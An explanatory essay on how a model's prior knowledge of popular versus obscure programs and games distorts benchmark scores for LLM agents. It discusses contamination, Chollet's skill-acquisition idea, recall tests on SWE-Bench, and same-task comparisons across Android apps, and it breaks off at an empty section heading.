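# How prior knowledge of a program distorts evaluations of LLM agents: popular versus obscure software and games

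## What a score on one program can and cannot show

Language-model agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in software, such as filling in spreadsheets, fixing bugs, booking flights and playing games. Developers and outside evaluators compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Many of these tasks use well-known programs, and a model has usually taken in a lot of text about such programs before the test. A high score may therefore come from a general ability to work out software, knowledge of the particular program, or both, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

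### Agents, training and scores

An agent is a language model that acts in a program over many steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. An agent asked to turn a column of figures into a chart might take a screenshot, open a menu, find that it is the wrong one and back out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language.

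The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the screenshots or text that the model receives, carries out the clicks and commands that the model outputs, and keeps notes between steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. A textbook on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab likewise treats the pair as a single test-taker. The harness can make a large difference to the score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzle games for testing AI, hired researchers to write harnesses while they had access to three of its games, then tested the harnesses on other games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report, says that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it ran inside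 such a harness, but stayed at 0% on another game. A model's apparent command of a program may therefore be partly the work of people who had a good idea of what the program would require.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a model. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many from the web, and adjust its internal connections until it has learned a broad range of information. For a popular program, these examples are likely to include manuals, forum threads, source code and walkthroughs.

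Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise ones they do not. Where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, that check can determine the reward. Agents often train inside software, so a model may have practised in a program as well as read about it.

A benchmark scores an agent by giving it tasks and checking the results. In Anthropic's vocabulary, a task has defined inputs and success criteria, each attempt is a trial, and a grader decides whether the trial passed. Good graders check the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, a good grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The headline figure is usually the share of tasks that the agent solves on the first try. But the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so each task has its own chance of success, perhaps 90% on one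 and 50% on another.

### Knowing the program without knowing the test

Domain familiarity is what a model has learned in training about a particular program, game, language or library. It is broader than contamination, which means that the test items or their answers were in the training data. Suppose an evaluator writes a new task that asks the model to cut the dog out of a photograph in GIMP, a free image editor, and save it on a transparent background. The task is not in any training set, but the model may still have learned which tool selects an outline, which menu exports the file, and that beginners tend to forget the step that makes transparency possible. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) makes the same distinction for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark built on popular Python code, where a model may recall an exact bug report and its fix, or may be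 more familiar with some codebases than others.

Contamination and familiarity need different remedies. Writing new tasks for the same program deals with contamination but doesn't reduce the agent's familiarity with the program.

### From popularity to the score

Popularity is a rough proxy for a model's familiarity with a program. A program that many people use attracts tutorials, questions and bug reports. Model developers collect much of this text for pre-training, and the model learns facts from it that help with some tasks. This is the main way popularity raises scores, but every step is unreliable. A bank's internal software may have fifty thousand users and almost no public documentation, while a niche open-source tool may have a small but very active forum. Developers also filter what they collect and remove duplicates, so the amount of text on the web is not the amount a model learned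 from. And knowing where the menus are helps little with a task whose hard part is judging which figures belong in a chart.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists current limits of AI, including weaker performance in languages that are rarer in training data and trouble with unfamiliar interfaces. Both are consistent with agents scoring higher on popular programs because they know more about them from training. But an unfamiliar interface may also be badly designed, so popular programs may yield higher scores for reasons other than prior knowledge.

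Popular programs may have better interfaces, since a company with millions of users can afford to test its designs. Their interfaces may at least be more conventional, with settings behind a gear icon and Ctrl+S for saving. An agent that knew nothing about such a program could still do well in it, because the design is clear or because the agent knows the conventions of software in general. The effect need not always favour popular programs, since some widely used professional tools have hundreds of menu items and a small obscure application may have five buttons.

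Developers also build training environments for programs that matter commercially. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that supply the labs with reinforcement learning environments, and found strong growth in business tasks such as manipulating spreadsheets and navigating Salesforce, a customer database. Turing, a company in this market, advertises interactive replicas of Salesforce, the project tracker Jira and the help-desk program Zendesk. A model trained in a replica is familiar with the program, but counting web pages about the program would not reveal that familiarity.

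The evaluators' choice of programs also affects the score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, requires the Chrome browser in 62 of its 108 tasks, whereas most specialised applications appear in one or two. The 3D program Blender appears in one. This choice determines how much popular programs count in the average, though it doesn't make any single task easier. The Chrome figure somewhat overstates the share of familiar software, because Chrome is often used only to reach a website that the benchmark's makers host themselves, which the agent may never have seen. Conversely, agents sometimes open VS Code, a popular code editor, as a scripting tool in tasks that don't call for it, so a task about an obscure program may be done partly in a familiar one.

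### Three claims that one score might support

When somebody reports that an agent solved 80% of its tasks in a program, they may want to conclude any of the following:

1. The agent does well in this program.
2. The agent does well on average across some stated population of programs.
3. The agent can work out programs that it knows little about.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on the validity of AI evaluations, argues that a claim needs stronger justification the further it is from what was measured. Each claim in this list is further from the measurement than the one before it, and familiarity with the program affects each one differently.

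A score used to show how well an agent works in one program should include the benefit of familiarity with that program, because knowledge is a legitimate part of competence. A company that wants invoices processed in Excel has no reason to care whether the agent remembers a formula or works it out. It would likewise hire an accountant with ten years of Excel experience over a gifted newcomer. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues at length against judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, but even it accepts that task performance is the right measure if and only if the task is the end goal. Taking familiarity out of the score would make it a worse guide to how the agent will handle the next invoice. Contamination is still a problem, because a remembered answer to a test item does not help with the next invoice.

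If a company uses many programs but has tested the agent only in Excel, familiarity becomes a sampling problem, because the agent may know the other programs less well. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars, because a different selection of questions might have given a different result. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

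The same reasoning applies to programs. Five hundred Excel tasks can measure an agent's Excel score precisely, but they provide almost no information about how its score varies between programs. If an agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across programs, an estimate of its average based on one randomly chosen program has a standard error of at least 20 points, however many tasks that program includes. Using sixteen randomly chosen programs could reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

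That arithmetic assumes that programs are drawn at random, but evaluators do not choose them that way. If they keep choosing programs that models know well, adding more such programs narrows the error bars around a biased estimate. The sample needs the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar programs as the population, so evaluators have to define that population. They could sensibly count each program once or weight programs by hours of use, but the two definitions give very different mixes.

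Familiarity is a confound when a score on one program is used to support a claim about unfamiliar programs. That claim concerns general agent skill, the ability to learn and operate a program that the model knows little about. Familiarity and general skill both affect the score, so nobody can separate their effects from the score alone. The argument that prior knowledge is a legitimate part of an agent's ability fails here, because the claim is about cases where that knowledge is missing.

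### Chollet's distinction

Chollet's paper provides the theory behind this. It separates skill, which is performance at a given task, from skill-acquisition efficiency. That efficiency is how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill across a range of tasks, taking into account how different those tasks are from what it has met before. General agent skill, as defined above, is closer to Chollet's efficiency than to what he calls skill. Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that this hides how well the system copes with anything new.

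High skill does not logically imply any ability to acquire more. A lookup table could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and handle a new situation by repeating the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited samples, such a table could "solve" any video game, but a table built for one game would be useless on another. In 2019 Chollet thought the neural networks of the day were conceptually close to such a table. That is too harsh for current agents, and even *ARC-AGI-3*, which comes from a foundation Chollet co-founded, credits recent reasoning models with some ability to adapt to new tasks.

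A person's skill at one program or game is usually good evidence that they can learn others. A strong chess player must have learned chess, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other things. A language model that learned to use a popular program from many forum threads has also shown that it can learn, but only from that much material. Its score does not show how well it would handle an unfamiliar program with what a person would have, which is an afternoon and perhaps a help page.

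Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither a system nor its developers have encountered. The developers' experience matters because they can build what they know into the system. By this standard, a program absent from all training text is still not new to an agent if engineers tuned the agent's harness on it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts Chollet's larger thesis that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The evaluation of agents does not depend on that dispute, because the lookup table shows that a system can be skilled without being efficient at acquiring skills.

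### A worked example with two agents

A small model shows what familiarity can do to a ranking. Another chapter of the AI measurement textbook, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, sets out the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) Splitting ability into two parts gives:

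log-odds of success = skill + familiarity − difficulty

Skill varies by agent, difficulty varies by task, and familiarity depends on both the agent and the program. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.

The numbers below are invented. Difficulty is 0 in both programs.

| | Skill | Familiarity, popular program | Success, popular program | Familiarity, obscure program | Success, obscure program |
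|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| Agent B | 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 0 | 73% |

An evaluator who tests only the popular program will find A ahead, 88% to 82%, but A trails by 23 points in the obscure program. Both results are valid. A company that works entirely in the popular program should choose A, and one that expects its agent to use unfamiliar software should choose B. If the work includes both kinds of program, the agent with the higher average depends on the mix. When half the work is in programs like the obscure one, B leads by 77% to 69%. A leads only when programs like the popular one make up more than about 79% of the work.

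The ranking flips because the two agents differ in familiarity with the popular program. If both had a familiarity of 2 with it, the program would be easier for both, and B would lead on both programs. In the plain Rasch model, the difficulty term cancels when two agents attempt the same task, so the same agent is stronger on every task. The textbook treats this constant order as a condition for measuring ability on a single scale, because a single ability number for each agent cannot represent an order that changes between items. A and B do not meet this condition. A leaderboard that averages over programs would still give each of them one score, but their order would hold only for that mix of programs.

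An evaluator could recover very little of this from the score on the popular program alone. A's 88% corresponds to log-odds of 2, which would also fit an agent with skill 2 and no familiarity. If the evaluator tests A in the obscure program as well, the log-odds fall from 2 to 0. Skill cancels out of that difference because the agent is the same, but the obscure program might just be harder.

Matched tasks make the two programs easier to compare. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) counts two tasks as the same when they share the goal, parameters, initial state and success condition, so "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" is one task in any clock application. Layout, wording and the number of steps can still differ, which can change the difficulty. Adding agent B, whose score falls by only 0.5 between the same two programs, removes some of the remaining doubt. Subtracting B's fall from A's cancels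 any extra difficulty that affects both agents equally. The remaining 1.5 is how much more A's familiarity favours the popular program than B's does, but how much familiarity helps each agent is still unknown. The 1.5 would also include the effect of an interface that happens to suit A's harness better than B's.

This subtraction works better in log-odds, because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near the top of the scale. A familiarity of 2 raises an agent from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 points, but it raises an agent that starts at 88% to 98%, a gain of only 10. Measured in percentage points, the second agent would seem to rely on its knowledge far less than the first.

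The formula also assumes that skill and familiarity simply add together. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models' reasoning depends on what they know. They do well in domains where the underlying model has enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers, and elsewhere their reasoning weakens along with their knowledge. The evidence is mostly where automation has worked so far, and developers' decisions about where to invest would produce much the same pattern. But if the argument is even partly right, an agent's skill varies with its knowledge of the program, and subtracting familiarity from its score on a popular program will overestimate its skill in an obscure one. The evaluator then has to establish which programs the agent does not know and test it on those.

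## How to find out what a model already knows about a program

Evaluators can estimate a model's familiarity with a program in three ways. They can count the public text or code about the program, quiz the model about it, or ask the model to recall a detail it could hardly know without having seen the source. A count only indicates what the model may have read, whereas quizzes and recall tasks test the model itself. None of these methods directly measures how much the knowledge adds to an agent's score.

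### Counting public text and code

The simplest way to count is to search for a program, library or language by name. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, developers can tag a repository (a project's files and their history) with topics, so an evaluator can count the repositories with a given tag. For a library, the number of public files that import it is a better guide, because such a file usually contains an example of the library's use. EsoLang-Bench, a set of problems in rarely used programming languages, relied on repository counts, and other studies have picked uncommon libraries by counting the files that import them.

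GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, are a cruder measure. *The Recall Trap* (2026) used them to check whether memorisation explained a gain from changing how a tool selects code for a model. The gain was almost unrelated to stars (a rank correlation of about 0.12), which suggests that memorisation was not the cause. But all the repositories came from SWE-Bench Verified, and even astropy, with about 4,000 stars against scikit-learn's 60,000, is a popular Python project, so the result can't show what happens with obscure ones.

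Phrase searches can get closer to the training data. An evaluator interested in GIMP could count "Add Alpha Channel", the command that makes transparency possible, instead of the program's name. This also avoids counting ordinary uses of words like "blender" and "excel" as mentions of the programs. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents an engine that can count phrases of any length in a corpus of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Engines of this kind use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. A computer finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, about 40 times each for a trillion tokens, and their positions in the list give the count.

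*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a model's output and finds passages in its training data that contain the same words. An evaluator could ask a model how to export an image from GIMP and see whether the answer repeats a manual. This requires access to the training data, which few developers publish. *Dolma* (2024) describes one exception, an open corpus of three trillion tokens that its makers used to train a small model, OLMo-1B. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, searching an open corpus gives only a guess at what the developer's own corpus contains.

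Exact matching also works poorly on code, because programmers copy functions and rename the variables, and every new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

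A low count may also be misleading for new code. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in 580 repositories created after the reported training cutoffs of three older models, including GPT-4o. About 15% of the repositories showed strong signs, apparently because new repositories reuse old code. One of them collected several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

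Private training data are a bigger problem because a web search can't find them. An AI developer might, for example, pay experts to record thousands of demonstrations in an accounting package that has almost no public documentation. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests models on Earthborne Rangers, which the researchers chose partly because it is obscure, but they say that the boundaries of training data have become harder to understand as AI companies spend billions of dollars on data.

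Counts also miss any practice a model had in replicas of programs during reinforcement learning, because that practice adds no pages to the web. A high public count is therefore better evidence that a model knows a program than a low count is that it doesn't.

### Closed-book quizzes

In a closed-book quiz, the evaluator writes questions about a program, has the model answer them without access to the program, and counts the correct answers. Unlike a search of public text, a quiz can detect knowledge that came from private data.

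*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gave models a quiz and also had them play six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The games generate new levels for each run, so a model is unlikely to have seen the levels it plays. It may still have learned NetHack's rules, which players have written up in detail on a public wiki.

The quiz asked what happens if a NetHack player eats rotten food, eats too much, or climbs the stairs on the first level (which ends the game at once). It also asked whether it is wise to turn a monster invisible or pray to an angry god. The researchers graded each answer against the wiki and noted whether the model recognised the action as a mistake. They then checked whether the same model avoided the mistake when playing as an agent.

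GPT-4o got all five answers at least partly right and recognised every mistake. As an agent, it still ate rotten food and climbed out of the dungeon. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", meaning that a model can state a fact but does not act on it.

Some failures in their results may instead reflect a lack of knowledge. Six of the seven models left the dungeon by the first staircase, and three of those six had also answered the question about it incorrectly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had both answered correctly and recognised the mistake. On overeating, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the wrong answer and drew the wrong conclusion, but avoided the mistake in play. For the questions about invisible monsters and angry gods, the situation never arose in 11 of 14 cases, so the models' knowledge could not affect their play.

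All the models played NetHack itself badly. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% on a scale where 0 is the start of the game and 100 is a win. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models play.

*FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, ran a similar check by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten questions about five of the games, including one about the combination of a padlock. Claude got none right. Three of GPT-4o's answers showed contamination or hallucination, mixing details from the game with invented ones. Asked about a street in a Sherlock Holmes game, GPT-4o correctly said that there was a boy there and that the player could obtain a newspaper, but it suggested buying the newspaper in a shop instead of getting it from the boy.

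This is weak evidence that GPT-4o knew the games better. If the two models were equally familiar with them, a difference of three to zero would still arise by chance about one time in five. It is also easy to guess that a street in a Sherlock Holmes story would have a boy and a newspaper. An evaluator could estimate how much guessing contributes by asking similar questions about a game that doesn't exist.

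GPT-4o nevertheless played worse than Claude. In the same harness, GPT-4o reached 4.6% of the milestones across the 34 games and Claude reached 6.6%. Claude reached 17.1% with its own computer-use tools. In the shared harness, GPT-4o did not beat Claude even in the three games it seemed to know something about. Both models scored 0% in the Sherlock Holmes game and below 1% in *Pico Sim Date*. In *Camping Room Escape*, GPT-4o scored 11% and Claude scored 22%.

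*FlashAdventure* treats this as another knowing-doing gap. The comparison between models doesn't show that GPT-4o's knowledge was useless, though. That knowledge could have raised GPT-4o's score, and Claude may still have scored higher because it had more general skill. A fairer test would compare GPT-4o's results on games it knows with its results on equally hard games it doesn't.

### Why knowing does not guarantee doing

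A quiz question describes a situation and asks for the relevant fact, whereas an agent in the middle of a game has to notice that the food in its pack is rotten, connect that with what it knows, and choose another action while dealing with monsters and hunger. Agents can also fail to act on information they have been given. Paglieri and colleagues found that agents died of overeating even when their instructions advised against it.

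How much a fact helps a model also depends on what else the task requires. FlashAdventure gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints from a walkthrough when it got stuck. In the Sherlock Holmes game, it reached only one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints, but all of them in 758 turns with hints. In *Computer Office Escape*, which depends on recognising visual patterns, it missed even the first milestone with hints. Two models with the same quiz score could therefore benefit from their knowledge to very different degrees, as could the same model in two different programs.

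Newer models still have trouble turning correct beliefs into good actions. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the model wrote down what it thought was going wrong, such as congestion at the port, and then placed an order. All four identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. The two that identified them slightly faster still ran up higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that ignores all warning signs. Some losses came from ordering too little too late, and others from paying more for protection than it was worth.

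*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between beliefs and actions in three families of open-weight models playing strategic games. However, both studies concern beliefs about the current situation, not facts that a model remembers from training. They show that the general problem persists in models newer than those of 2024, but they don't measure how often current agents ignore what they know about a particular program.

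Quizzing a model about a program is more useful for choosing test programs than for correcting scores. If the model can't name the program's menus or explain its rules, the program is a reasonable candidate for a test of general agent skill. However, a model that has practised in the program through reinforcement learning may operate it well without being able to describe it. Nobody can convert a quiz score of 90% into a number of points to subtract from the model's evaluation score.

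### Naming the faulty file

The best-known recall task comes from Liang and colleagues. They used SWE-Bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from bug reports, or "issues", in 12 Python repositories. An agent normally gets the issue and the code. Liang and colleagues instead gave models only the issue text and the repository's name, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 or 2025. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the real fix. The repositories average about 760 Python files, so guessing would almost never work.

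A model might name the right file by making an informed guess. One fix in scikit-learn is in `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, and someone who knows how the project arranges its files could work that out from a complaint about ridge regression. A correct answer may therefore reflect contamination, which Liang and colleagues call instance-specific memorisation, or uneven familiarity with repositories, which they call repository-bias memorisation.

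To tell these apart, the researchers added other issues from SWE-Bench, newer issues from three of the same repositories, and issues from pandas and PyTorch, two Python projects outside the benchmark. The table gives the accuracies from the paper's charts and their averages over the ten models. The last column excludes issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | Lowest and highest model | Average | Average without path clues |
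|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 60–76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-Bench issues | 57–71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 43–59% | 50% | 39% |
| pandas and PyTorch | 38–53% | 46% | 38% |

The paper's text doesn't match its chart in two places. The range for the newer issues is 50–68% in the text but 43–59% in the chart, and the top score of 76% is listed as o3-mini's in the introduction but as o3's in the chart.

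Liang and colleagues overstate how strongly the low scores on pandas and PyTorch show that models know the SWE-Bench repositories unusually well. In the chart, average accuracy falls by 17 points between SWE-Bench Verified and newer issues in the same repositories, and by only 4 more points on pandas and PyTorch. Without path clues, the further drop on pandas and PyTorch is about 1 point. Most of the drop therefore occurs within repositories that the models supposedly know well, which fits recall of specific issues better than familiarity with the repositories.

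The drop may have other causes. Newer issues may be harder, or may involve files that developers moved or added after the models were trained. The pandas and PyTorch issues were the earliest available, so their files may also have been in different places from the ones a model learned best.

The experiment also didn't test obscure code. Pandas and PyTorch are among the most widely used Python projects, and the researchers chose them because models had almost certainly trained on them. The fall from 76% to 53% is a difference between popular repositories. Accuracy was much lower, at 20–36%, on a set of C# repositories of similar size, but C# is also a widely used language.

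A second task from the same study supports the contamination explanation. The researchers deleted the functions that a fix had changed, asked the models to rewrite them, and measured what share of five-token sequences matched the real fix. Claude Opus 4 matched 35.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and 18.3% on newer issues from the same repositories, about the same as its 17.7% on pandas and PyTorch. On SWE-Bench Verified, its output matched the fix more closely than it matched the faulty original (28.8%). On the newer issues, its output was slightly closer to the faulty version, as one would expect if the model remembered the repository but not the fix.

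### Recall in newer models

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that later models can still reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, changing its approach along the way. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much information. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate.

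One of its examples is closer to familiarity than to contamination. The tests for a task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI counts this as a sign of contamination, but an experienced Django programmer might also know it from the release notes.

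*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports recall rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, and human experts checked whether it gave correct details that it had not yet been shown. Each model showed recall on more than 65% of the issues, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the fix or its tests. The 18% figure is better evidence of contamination, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from general knowledge of the repository.

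Models differ in how much they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build 186 existing open-source projects from a specification, then measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 projects, and Fable 5 reached 98% on one. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. The projects were the same for every model, so a count of public code could not have predicted this difference. Such a count misses differences in what agents know, and those differences can cause an evaluation to rank the agents in the wrong order.

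Low overlap between a model's solution and the original does not rule out familiarity with the program. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions to refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, with the originals. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.16 or lower on both similarity measures. That is evidence against copying, but a model that knows a codebase well can also write its own solution quickly.

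Recall matters less if the agent can find the same information by searching. To measure how much familiar code helps agents that have full access to a repository, Chen and colleagues changed the project's own names without changing how the program behaved. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Renaming alone lowered the share of solved issues by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points in the three models tested this way. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 37.2% and took 63% more actions. When the researchers also reworded the issues and rearranged and rewrote some of the code, the four models lost 6.0 to 14.4 points. In one Django task, the agent found the same fix as before but took 217 actions instead of 37.

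The new names could simply be worse, since `LedgerSuite` suggests a database query less clearly than `QuerySet` does. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 issues that users had filed after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, and took only 8% more actions with them. This supports familiarity as the explanation, but the check covers one model that solved about 19 issues, so it could have missed a real loss of a few percentage points. The changes also leave much of a project's structure intact, so an agent may still recognise Django under its new names.

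## The same task in a different application

Chen and colleagues made code less familiar by renaming it. With graphical programs, evaluators can instead leave the software unchanged and set the same task in different apps, such as adding a meeting to each of several calendar apps. These experiments have found sizeable gaps in performance between apps, but most have not separated the effect of familiarity from differences in difficulty.

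### Where knowledge helps

One task in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) asks an agent to add a one-hour budget review to a phone calendar, starting at 14:00 on 15 October 2023 and repeating every week forever. Suppose an agent has to do this in Google Calendar, which its model's training data covers extensively, and then in an invented calendar that is absent from that data.

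The agent has to translate the goal into the program's terms. In Google Calendar, "every week forever" means changing "Does not repeat" to "Every week" and leaving the other settings alone. In the invented calendar, a repeating event might be called a "series" and have a field for the number of occurrences, so the agent has to work out whether leaving it blank means forever or just once.

The agent also has to recognise the controls. An agent familiar with Google Calendar would press the plus sign to create an event. In the invented calendar, the plus sign might add a new calendar, and creating an event might require holding a finger on a day, a gesture that nothing on the screen would reveal.

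An agent benefits from being able to predict what each tap will do. If it has learned that the cross at the top of the form discards the event, it won't tap the cross to close a menu. An agent without that knowledge can try things and look at the result, but each attempt uses a step, and evaluators usually limit the number of steps.

Knowing which screens to go through matters more as tasks get longer. Google Calendar has the title, time and repeat setting on one form. If the invented calendar shows the repeat setting only after the user saves the event, an agent can waste many steps looking for it on the form. Rawles and colleagues saw something similar in a notes app, where their agent kept searching for a "delete all" button that didn't exist instead of deleting the notes one at a time.

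Finally, the agent has to detect when the task is complete. Tapping a tick in the invented calendar might confirm the repeat setting without saving the event, so an agent that treated that tap as the last step would stop one tap too early.

General agent skill can make up for missing knowledge at each of these points, since an agent can open menus, read labels and go back. Some failures also have little to do with familiarity. The agent that attempted the budget review failed because it didn't notice that the "All-day" box was unticked.

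### AndroidWorld and OSWorld

The budget review is one of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, which cover 20 Android apps. The benchmark randomly fills in names, dates and other details for each run, then checks the device's state to see whether the agent succeeded. When it came out, the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks and two software engineers completed 80%. People also struggle with unfamiliar interfaces, which caused some of the engineers' errors. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) has since reported an agent score of 100%, and it cites a vendor's page that reports the same score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

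OSWorld is the best-known equivalent of AndroidWorld for desktop computers. Rawles and colleagues list it as having 369 tasks in nine applications. Unlike AndroidWorld, it starts each task from the same state every time, so an agent can score well without looking at the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a frontier model's successful runs and wrote a script that blindly repeated the same clicks and keystrokes. The script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, against 70.6% for the model. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

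The experiment shows how far an agent that can't otherwise use the software could get by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. It doesn't show that any model has memorised OSWorld. AndroidWorld makes this approach harder by randomising task details, but each task still belongs to one app, so an agent could score 100% by learning 20 apps very well.

### AnyAppBench

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* presents AnyAppBench, a benchmark that tests agents on the same tasks in different apps. It has ten categories of app, such as calendars, contacts and maps, with ten task templates in each. The benchmark pairs every template with every app in its category, for a total of 520 pairs across 52 apps. Eleven of the apps count as AndroidWorld originals and 41 are new. Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task.

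Apps store their data differently, so the researchers wrote a separate check for each pair to apply the same condition for success in every app. They also confirmed that a person could finish each task with the six actions available to the agents, which include tapping, swiping and typing. They fixed the list of apps before testing any agent.

Eleven agents used no separate model to locate controls on the screen. On average, they succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 percentage points with a confidence interval of 9.1 to 14.1. Two more agents combined a planner from OpenAI or Google with a separate model of this kind, and including them raises the averages to 43.6% and 31.4%. All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, both on AndroidWorld's templates and on the new templates.

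The interval is too narrow for a claim about apps in general. The researchers calculated it by resampling individual results, but nine of the ten categories have only one original app. A different choice of originals could move the gap by more than the interval suggests.

The paper's appendix gives results for each app, so the categories can be compared. The figures below are averages over all 13 agents and all ten templates in a category.

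| Category | Original app | Success, original | Success, new apps | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Google Contacts | 69.7% | 30.6% | 39 |
| Clock | Google Clock | 83.1% | 52.7% | 30 |
| Music | Retro Music | 34.2% | 19.6% | 15 |
| Tasks | Tasks.org | 40.0% | 27.4% | 13 |
| Notes | Joplin and Markor | 37.9% | 24.9% | 13 |
| Calendar | Simple Calendar Pro | 32.1% | 19.0% | 13 |
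| Finance | Pro Expense | 32.6% | 20.4% | 12 |
| Text messages | Simple SMS Messenger | 73.6% | 65.2% | 8 |
| File manager | Material Files | 47.7% | 44.6% | 3 |
| Maps | OsmAnd | 33.4% | 35.8% | −2 |

The paper is inconsistent about which clock app is the original. It lists "Clock" as the original and Google Clock as a new app, but uses Google Clock as the original in its results. Google Clock is more likely to be the original because AndroidWorld uses the apps built into an emulated Pixel phone. The appendix figures give an overall drop of about 15 points if Google Clock is the original and about 10 if the other app is. Neither matches the 12.2 points in the main text, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

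Results also varied widely among the new apps, with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points for a typical agent. In the contacts category, average success ranged from 14% in Connect You to 49% in Simple Contacts Pro SE. In the calendar category, agents did better in one new app, Fossify Calendar (37%), than in the original, but averaged only 11% in another, Etar. Fossify Calendar is a fork of Simple Calendar Pro, meaning its developers started from that app's code. Prior knowledge of one would therefore apply to the other despite the different name, which is a reason to compare interfaces before calling an app new.

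### Do stronger agents lose more?

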